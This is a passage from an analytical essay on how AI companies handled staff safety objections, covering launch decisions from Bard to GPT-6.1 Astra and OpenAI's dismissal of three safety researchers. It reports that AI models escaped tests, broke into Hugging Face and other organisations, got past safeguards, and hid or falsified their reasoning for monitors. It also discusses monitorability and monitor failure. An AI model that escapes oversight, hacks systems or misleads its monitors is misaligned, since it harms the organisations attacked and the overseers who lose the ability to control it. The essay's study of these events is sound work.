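The industry's expected growth may also matter. Kaplan and colleagues cite research by Graham, Harvey and Puri indicating that impatient and optimistic chief executives are more likely to work at companies with high expected growth. They add that causation could run in either direction, since an optimistic chief executive may also produce optimistic forecasts. AI developers have some of the highest growth expectations of any companies, and David Robinson complained that OpenAI's culture began with optimism.

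The public listings that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could favour a different kind of successor. Decressin and colleagues report that when companies told ghSMART they wanted a sale or a public listing, its interviewers rated candidates with better interpersonal skills as more capable of achieving it. A chief executive chosen for skill with investors may or may not also listen well to reviewers.

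Boards do not always pick the boldest person, as the best-known attempt to replace an AI chief executive shows. After removing Altman in November 2023, OpenAI's board made the company's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider who had publicly favoured slowing AI development. Shear lasted about three days before Altman returned. Staff who can threaten to leave also influence succession, and in this case they did not want the more cautious candidate.

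Promotion has not excluded people who worry about AI, either. In akrolsmir's copy of the July letter about pacing AI research, the first names include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist, and Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan. Kaplan is a co-founder, but Pachocki and Chen rose to their posts inside OpenAI, which they could not have done if it strictly refused to promote cautious people. However, signing the letter did not commit them to delaying any of their own projects.

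### What staff say about their careers

Few people at AI companies have publicly described how promotion works. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped launch OpenAI's coding tool Codex, did so after leaving. He wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the company promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out, and that skill at presentations or office politics counted for less than elsewhere. This is close to what ghSMART calls execution. French-Owen admired the company and thought it did more safety work than outsiders assumed, so he did not mean this as a complaint.

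His account suggests why a reviewer might struggle to advance there. An engineer with a good idea ends up with a product that thousands of colleagues have heard of. A reviewer's best idea may be to delay the product, and if she is right, there may be no accident to prove it. So the engineer can rise faster even if nobody punishes the reviewer.

Other testimony is about the companies' priorities more than individual careers. Staff were making the complaint in the headline of TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* well before the resignations of 2026. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He and Evan Hubinger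 at Anthropic both spoke under their own names, which suggests that well-known researchers can voice alarm and keep their jobs. It is less clear whether a less famous colleague who did the same would still be promoted.

OpenAI's plan to count safety in some leaders' performance reviews is an attempt to change the competition for promotion. In the example with ten managers, deducting slightly more than 2 points from every bold success would let a cautious manager win every time. But whoever made the deduction would have to know which successes had depended on ignoring a reviewer. The reviewer's objection would need to be in the manager's file when the promotion committee met, perhaps a year after the launch.

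The companies could check whether caution hurts people's chances of promotion by comparing staff who had objected to a launch with similar staff who had not. One company's records for one year would probably not settle the question. Suppose a company normally promotes 20 per cent of such staff in a year, and 40 of them have objected. If objecting made no difference, the company would expect to promote about eight of the 40. Even if it promoted only four, the shortfall could be chance, because luck alone would produce a result that low or lower 7.6 per cent of the time. Several companies would have to pool their records, or one would have to keep count for several years.

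## What happened to objections before launches and tests

Companies do not publish their promotion files, but staff, reporters and the companies themselves have described several launches, tests and training runs in enough detail to compare. The company went ahead after staff raised a concern in four of these cases and waited in four others, though it is often unclear whether anyone inside had asked it to wait.

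### Google's Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Nico Grant and Karen Weise, New York Times, 2023) reports that two employees who reviewed Google's AI products had recommended blocking the release because they thought Bard's answers were inaccurate and dangerous. Two people familiar with the process told the reporters that Jen Gennai, the director of Google's responsible innovation group, removed the recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the risks.

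Gennai replied that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. Google said it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of its internal debates.

The two sides disagree about what Gennai did to the list of risks, but her explanation is consistent with the claim that she removed the recommendation. If she did, she may have stopped the objection before any more senior executive could override it. Those executives almost certainly knew that employees were worried, though. Davey Alba and Julia Love (2023) reported in Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* that one employee thought Bard's advice on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. Nearly 7,000 people saw an internal message in which another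 employee begged the company not to launch Bard.

Calling Bard an experiment also meant that reviewers could still list its dangers but could no longer say they were too great.

### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Leaders had already set the launch date, and testers squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

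Many of the unhappy employees expected GPT-4o to pass its tests. They objected that OpenAI was testing too little, so the absence of a catastrophe does not show they were wrong.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, defended the tests. He said a week was long enough to complete them, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". In April he had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team held rehearsals for a few weeks and arranged for human evaluators to stand by in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

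The fallback plan was a good idea because executives would have lost much less if the test results had been alarming. A reviewer who finds a problem just before a launch usually has to ask executives to give up the launch date. Here, they had agreed before the tests to give up only the newer version.

But the plan could help only with problems that testers found within the week. Suppose four weeks of testing would find a certain flaw 80 per cent of the time, and the chance of finding it, if nobody has yet, is the same every week. One week would then find it only

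1 − 0.2^(1/4) = 33 per cent

of the time. The fallback plan would do nothing about the other two-thirds.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she recognised that the launch had been stressful for staff. OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. It did not delay the launch, but it promised more time for testing in future, apparently in response to the objections. The preparedness team member recalled, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

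OpenAI had probably hurried other launches before GPT-4o. William Saunders, who resigned in February, three months before that launch, later described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

### An update that felt slightly off

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter people and agree with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the decision to launch and is unusually frank for a company's account of its own mistake.

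OpenAI's update had done well in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery, so it had to choose between the testers' feeling and the approval of users. It went with the users and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

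The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. Suppose one update in ten has a hidden fault of this kind, and users like faulty updates as often as sound ones. A good A/B result then tells the company nothing about the fault, and the chance of one stays at 10 per cent. Now suppose that testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of faulty updates and 10 per cent of sound ones. Their unease raises the chance of a fault to

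(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40 per cent.

Flattery makes A/B tests even less reliable, because many people enjoy it. A good result could be a symptom of the fault.

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches, even if nobody could measure the problems precisely and the A/B tests looked good. That should help testers who have only their own judgement to offer, though somebody still has to decide how much unease is enough to block a launch. OpenAI did not name the people who had approved the update.

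### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The most serious of the overridden warnings came from two OpenAI employees, who emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no additional security followed. Months after the warning, in July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages, published the story on 29 September.

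The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) is a shortened version of the same story. Its headline is slightly misleading, because this was an override: the executives answered the emails and gave the release date as their reason for continuing.

It is less clear who overrode the two employees, because the Times did not name the executives who answered the emails. OpenAI staff told the Times that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. If Altman never saw the emails, a rule that only the chief executive may override a safety objection would have made a difference.

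Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took all security reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its AI development. In the reply the Times printed, he did not deny that the exchange took place.

The two employees' warning was close to what later went wrong, since nobody was monitoring the test in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki later said the company had underestimated what it was testing. The employees had given executives a reason to check that estimate.

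Even so, better monitoring might not have prevented the attack. The emails were about whichever models were newest months earlier, and the company might have monitored those models better without extending the monitoring to the July test. A monitor can also fail, as in the later incident that David Robinson described, when one alerted staff but did not shut the model down.

The Times's evidence is stronger than in most such stories because its reporters read the messages, but its account of what happened afterwards relies on two unnamed employees. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed to readers.

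Outside researchers had more success with OpenAI because they could demonstrate the flaws they complained about. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems with help from an Anthropic model. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

In September Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chat logs. His report sat in the official queue until he contacted Stuckey and some friends at OpenAI. The company then fixed the flaw and paid his group $500. The employees who worried about monitoring had no comparable flaw to show anyone until models escaped.

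### OpenAI's pauses

By the autumn OpenAI was much more willing to wait. In August it had told research teams to hold their most capable training runs until they met new monitoring requirements. In late September it disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. A review of earlier activity had found more cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time. OpenAI paused training for its most advanced models, and on 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

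The model's escape, rather than an objection, is the most likely cause of the training pause, since OpenAI announced the two together. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the most likely case of an objection working. The Times reports that OpenAI attributed this decision to security concerns raised by its own researchers. OpenAI also said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

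But the researchers may have either argued against a release that executives wanted or reported bad test results to executives who needed no persuading. OpenAI was also dealing with about a dozen incidents in which its systems had hacked or tried to breach organisations, some of them American government agencies. A release that went wrong would have been far more embarrassing in September than in June. The Times story about the ignored emails appeared the day after OpenAI withheld the model, but the reporters had presumably asked the company for comment before then.

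In the terms of the earlier example, the summer's incidents had raised both the probability of harm, *p*, and the share of it the company could expect to bear, *s*. A purely self-interested executive might therefore have agreed in September to a delay he had refused a few months earlier, even if the reviewers and their authority had not changed.

### Anthropic's delays

In its first well-documented act of caution, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stricter of two sets of safeguards. The model had done better than earlier models at advising novices on how to make biological weapons, and the company could not rule out that it was dangerous enough to need those safeguards. "We want to bias towards caution," its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic had prepared the safeguards in advance, so it did not have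 to delay the launch.

Anthropic's more recent decisions did cause delays. Dario Amodei disclosed several in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also restricted internal use of one model while staff tested it further and strengthened its monitoring. Some news reports conflated these delays. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes both passages but describes the six weeks as a delay to a release.

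The six weeks in fact apply to pre-training, which had not yet begun. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, gives the main purposes as securing the model's weights and improving its alignment. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model.)

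No employee is known to have objected to starting in November. Amodei said Anthropic paused general releases because it examined its classifiers and found them inadequate. The pre-training delay is harder to explain, because he said it did not follow any security incident or credible concern about one. He also said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which he thought representative of the industry. Those problems may have been enough to prompt the delay without an employee objecting.

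Public pressure is another possible cause of the delay, but a protest and a declaration against Anthropic in November came too late to have caused the original decision, although both may have encouraged Amodei to publicise it. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. A few days before the protest, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

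Other pressures came early enough that they could have had an effect. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests. Jacob Coxon resigned in September, and senior colleagues openly supported him. That month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that work on preventing its risks needed time to keep up. If he meant this, he may have needed little persuading by November.

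The delay may also have been less costly than the incentive argument assumes. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement. Tech Trenches warns against reading much into the rise, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason. The delay had also been public for a month. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors like delays, but it suggests that this one did not frighten them.

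Amodei thinks restraint helps Anthropic recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A company that expects a delay to attract researchers will weigh that benefit against the lost revenue.

Critics dispute how much the delay achieves. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a company can lose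 much of its lead through a delay that barely changes when dangerous systems arrive.

Outsiders cannot check the dates either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule or will see when pre-training begins. But its author believes the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

### The eight decisions compared

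| Decision | Objection | Who decided | Reason given | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: launch of Bard, March 2023 | Two reviewers thought its answers inaccurate and dangerous | Gennai reportedly removed their recommendation; Google launched | Bard was a limited experiment | Launched | Unnamed sources; Gennai disputes part of their account |
| OpenAI: launch of GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety staff thought the testing rushed | Company leaders | One week was enough | Launched on time, with some features held back | Three unnamed critics, one unnamed defender and a company statement |
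| OpenAI: GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers felt the behaviour was off | OpenAI, no names given | Good evaluations and user tests | Launched, then withdrawn | The company's own admission |
| OpenAI: tests of new models, months before July 2026 | Two employees thought monitoring inadequate | Top executives, no names given | Models had to come out on time | Tests went on without added security | Emails that reporters read; unnamed staff on what followed |
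| OpenAI: training of its most advanced models, September 2026 | None known | OpenAI, no names given | A model had got past new safeguards | Paused | Company announcement |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers had security concerns | OpenAI, no names given | The concerns, and unauthorised behaviour | Withheld | Company announcement; the researchers' exact advice is unknown |
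| Anthropic: general release of new models, 2026 | None known | Anthropic, no names given | Misuse classifiers below standard | Paused | Amodei's essay |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model, November 2026 | None known | Anthropic, no names given | Security of weights; alignment | Delayed to January at the earliest | Amodei's essay and the prospectus; outsiders cannot check the dates |

### Deadlines, measurements and timing

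Objections seem to fare worse close to a launch, but with only eight decisions the pattern could easily be luck. Three of the four overrides came under time pressure. Bard's reviewers objected in the month of its release, GPT-4o's testers were working towards a date in May, and the executives who answered the emails about monitoring said that models had to come out on time. The fourth override, the flattery case, has no reported deadline. But two of the four decisions to wait also postponed launches, those of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's new models. If the five launches under time pressure were spread at random among the eight decisions, at least three would fall among the overrides half the time.

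The kind of evidence behind an objection may matter more. OpenAI's testers felt that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, but the company relied on an A/B test instead. Hacktron could show that its break-in worked, and OpenAI eventually paid for the information. Anthropic held back models after finding that its classifiers fell short of a standard. A reviewer who wants four more weeks would probably have a stronger case with a test that the model fails, but that is difficult if she needs the extra weeks to run the test.

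Opus 4 is an exception, because Anthropic chose the stricter safeguards on evidence it considered inconclusive. A month earlier, OpenAI had launched the flattering update on evidence that was also inconclusive. Anthropic interpreted its policy as requiring caution when it could not rule out a danger, while OpenAI had no such rule for a model's personality. This comparison suggests that a reviewer's doubts are more likely to affect a decision when the company has agreed beforehand to treat doubt as a reason for caution. But caution was also easier for Anthropic, which had its safeguards ready, than for OpenAI, which would have had to withhold the update altogether, and that difference might explain the two decisions just as well.

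The four overrides began before the Hugging Face break-in, and at least three of the four decisions to wait came after it. (Amodei dated the other, the pause in general releases, only as "recently".) By the autumn the models were more capable, the public was more alarmed, staff were more outspoken and executives had seen what unmonitored models could do. Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of these changes. At least one company appears to have waited without such a shock. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June, before the break-in, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

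Unhappy staff told reporters about most of the overrides, while the companies announced the decisions to wait. Staff tend to blame deadlines and companies tend to emphasize their standards, so the same decision can sound quite different depending on who describes it, as the two accounts of GPT-4o's testing week show.

Hindsight is also a problem, because the break-in gave reporters a reason to look for old warnings at OpenAI. If staff at every company email executives each month with worries about testing, some warning will come before any incident, whether or not the warning was a good one. A useful comparison would include warnings that executives rejected without harm and incidents that nobody had predicted.

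Google, Meta and Anthropic also had models escape from tests and attack other systems in 2026. It is not publicly known whether their staff had given similar warnings. If they had not, such an accident can happen without a company overriding anyone's objections, and the emails at OpenAI explain less about its accident than they seem to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, told the Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI because of its poor security and sloppy training, but that other companies were not much better.

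### The dispute over unreleased models

A larger disagreement is still unresolved. Mills reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November 2026) that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

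If the sources are right about the hidden reasoning, models have become much harder to monitor. A reviewer may read a model's written reasoning, find nothing wrong, and approve a dangerous model. One researcher said of models smarter than people, "They will in fact be able to trick us successfully."

Some people in these debates think better technical work can fix the problem. Others would stop releasing frontier models to the public and use them only inside the companies. Still others want the companies to stop training new models.

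Keeping a model inside the company would make it harder for criminals to misuse it but would not stop the model from misbehaving on its own. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and mentioned the pre-training delay. OpenAI's spokesperson said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

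Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that her report contained no response from executives to that specific allegation, although Anthropic's remark about costs comes close.

Mills's account is difficult to assess. Mills names none of the sources, and it is unclear how many work at each company or how many have told an executive their view. The companies have not published the test results that alarmed the sources. Two dozen people are also a small fraction of the staff. But some leaders have said publicly that they are worried too. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

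Politicians responded quickly. Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year, but neither could settle the argument inside the companies.

Amodei had accepted several delays, but in an essay six days after the Axios report he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that people could build AI safely. Lifland disagrees, and wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate an agreement with China. If the talks failed, he would want the companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

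The essay does not establish which models the worried employees meant, or whether Anthropic has held back the same ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* points out that the company had meanwhile continued to release others, including updates to its top models. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, which would take the final decision away from executives like him.

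For now, Anthropic decides when to start pre-training its next model, and it could do so in January. Amodei said the company might wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". As Tech Trenches complains, Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means.

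## What happens to the people who object

An Anthropic employee who thinks January is too early would have to say so to people who influence her pay and her next job. Before speaking, she would probably think about what happened to others who objected.

### Why staff keep quiet

James Detert and Amy Edmondson studied why people hold back useful warnings in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011). They began with about 190 interviews at a multinational technology company. Many people explained their silence by general rules about how to behave at work, which they followed whether or not their own boss had ever punished anyone. In later surveys of other working adults, Detert and Edmondson measured belief in five of these rules:

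- A boss who helped to create something will take criticism of it personally.
- Do not raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Do not go over your boss's head.
- Do not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will damage your career.

People who believed the rules more firmly tended to keep quiet more often, even after accounting for other known influences. The surveys cannot show that believing the rules causes silence, since people who have kept quiet may adopt them afterwards as an excuse.

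The reviewer who wants four more weeks could easily break several of these rules. She lacks solid data because she has not yet run the tests. She may be going over her boss's head if she writes to a safety committee, or embarrass him if she speaks at the launch meeting. An executive who sincerely welcomes objections may therefore hear very few, unless he specifically asks for doubts that nobody can prove yet.

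People who object have some reason to fear for their careers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, resigning under duress or having their duties significantly changed.

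That figure covers at most a few dozen people, all in fraud cases. It probably overstates the risk of making an ordinary complaint, because problems that managers quietly fix never become public scandals.

Money seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. They exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care but only 14 per cent elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues attribute much of this difference to a law that gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. A reviewer who points out that a lawful launch needs more testing gets no such reward.

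### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had "parted ways" with three safety researchers, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. Tomek Korbak studied monitorability and was the technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni tested models for misalignment and also worked on that investigation.

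All three had recently voiced alarm in public. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

The fullest account of the events is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It begins with a disagreement over how AI models should reason. Much monitoring depends on the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. During the summer, people at several companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down.

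Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt a copy with the company's secrets removed.

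Meanwhile, OpenAI was deciding how much METR could see. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR might not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

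On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but he also worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the Signal chats with Greenblatt were set to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

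### What each side says

Both sides accept that Korbak and Balesni had dealt with outside researchers, that staff had used Signal, and that Wang had access to an executive's email. They disagree about whether any of this justified dismissal.

| Point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They had pressed for safety and worked with outside groups | They repeatedly broke clear policies on sensitive information |
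| Contact with outsiders | It was part of their jobs, and they shared no confidential information | They mishandled information, and not only in dealings with an outside evaluator |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are basic security practice | Signal was not approved, but it was not the only reason |
| Wang's email access | OpenAI gave it as the reason for dismissing her | The access itself was not a problem |
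| Leak to The Information | They were not the source | It has not publicly accused them of being the source |
| Explanation given | They received nothing in writing about what they had mishandled | Employment matters should generally stay private |

Wang's account is the most detailed. OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox so that she could help with recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access nearly a year before her dismissal, but it did not, and she could not remove it herself. Her phone displayed the two inboxes together, and in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. "None of this was hidden," she wrote in a post quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

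If OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access, it may have objected to how often she used it or what she did with the information. The company has not said. The researchers also mention a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared. They say OpenAI never raised this with them and that the rumour rests on a mistaken assumption.

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They wrote that conduct the company had considered normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for sudden dismissal. They said that the investigation of the break-in had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its policies as the work went on. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, let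 its researchers talk openly with outside safety groups, and set clear rules on how staff could work with those groups.

Korbak wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed him because he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). CBS News's *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* reports Balesni's claim that OpenAI fired the researchers for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation".

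OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the company would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed that protecting monitorability would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and said that contracts with outside assessors were almost ready. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already told staff in an internal memo that it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

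### Weighing the two accounts

OpenAI's account is plausible in some respects. The researchers had openly criticised the company for some time and kept their jobs. By their count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter on pacing AI research, and there are no reports that the company dismissed the others for signing. A genuine leak inquiry would also naturally reach these three, because the leaked story was about monitorability, which they discussed with outsiders more than most of their colleagues did. If OpenAI had found something serious, it might have legal reasons not to publish it.

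Some facts favour the researchers. OpenAI has not said what information it accuses them of mishandling. Wang says the company gave her one reason. OpenAI then told the Journal that the conduct in question was not a problem in itself. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, so no one can judge a complaint about how he did it without details. OpenAI also dismissed three people on the same afternoon, though their cases seem quite different.

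Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in a colleague who caused less trouble. To find out, someone would have to see how the company treats staff who use Signal or open the wrong email but have never objected.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. The answers were due on 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

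### How a justified dismissal can silence colleagues

Colleagues don't need to believe the researchers to become more careful. Suppose an employee would lose $5 million in pay and shares if OpenAI dismissed her. Before October she put the chance of dismissal for raising a particular objection at 0.1 per cent, an expected loss of $5,000. Now she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the dismissals were retaliation. If they were, she puts her own risk at 3 per cent, and if they were not, it is still 0.1 per cent. Her overall risk is

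0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 0.97 per cent,

and her expected loss is $48,500. Objecting has become almost ten times as expensive for her, although she thinks OpenAI was probably in the right.

An OpenAI employee might become more cautious even if she were certain that the company was in the right, because she would know that it had dismissed three people for mishandling information but not what they had done. If she works with METR, she cannot tell whether a message she sent last week was acceptable. The safest course is to send fewer messages, so METR learns less. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were already afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and people still at OpenAI have hardly commented, which could mean that they are afraid or that they disagree with him.

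OpenAI's support for the letter's recommendations does little to reassure them. thezvi pointed out that the company would have expressed strong support whether or not it meant it. He thought it would have to give something up or otherwise show credibly that it was sincere, and he called clear rules on working with outsiders an early test. Those rules would help whatever happened in October, because employees could check a message against them before sending it.

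### Earlier cases

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had criticised the paper and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also sent colleagues an email complaining about how the company treated women and minorities. Google answered that it was accepting her resignation immediately, and said that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

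Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant research and that internal reviewers had received a day's notice instead of the required two weeks. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru. The company said Mitchell had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

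Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is closer to the October dismissals. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until April 2024, when the company reportedly fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for leaking. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was not clear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive, and that colleagues often did the same. He had also sent board members a memo saying that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He said the company told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him.

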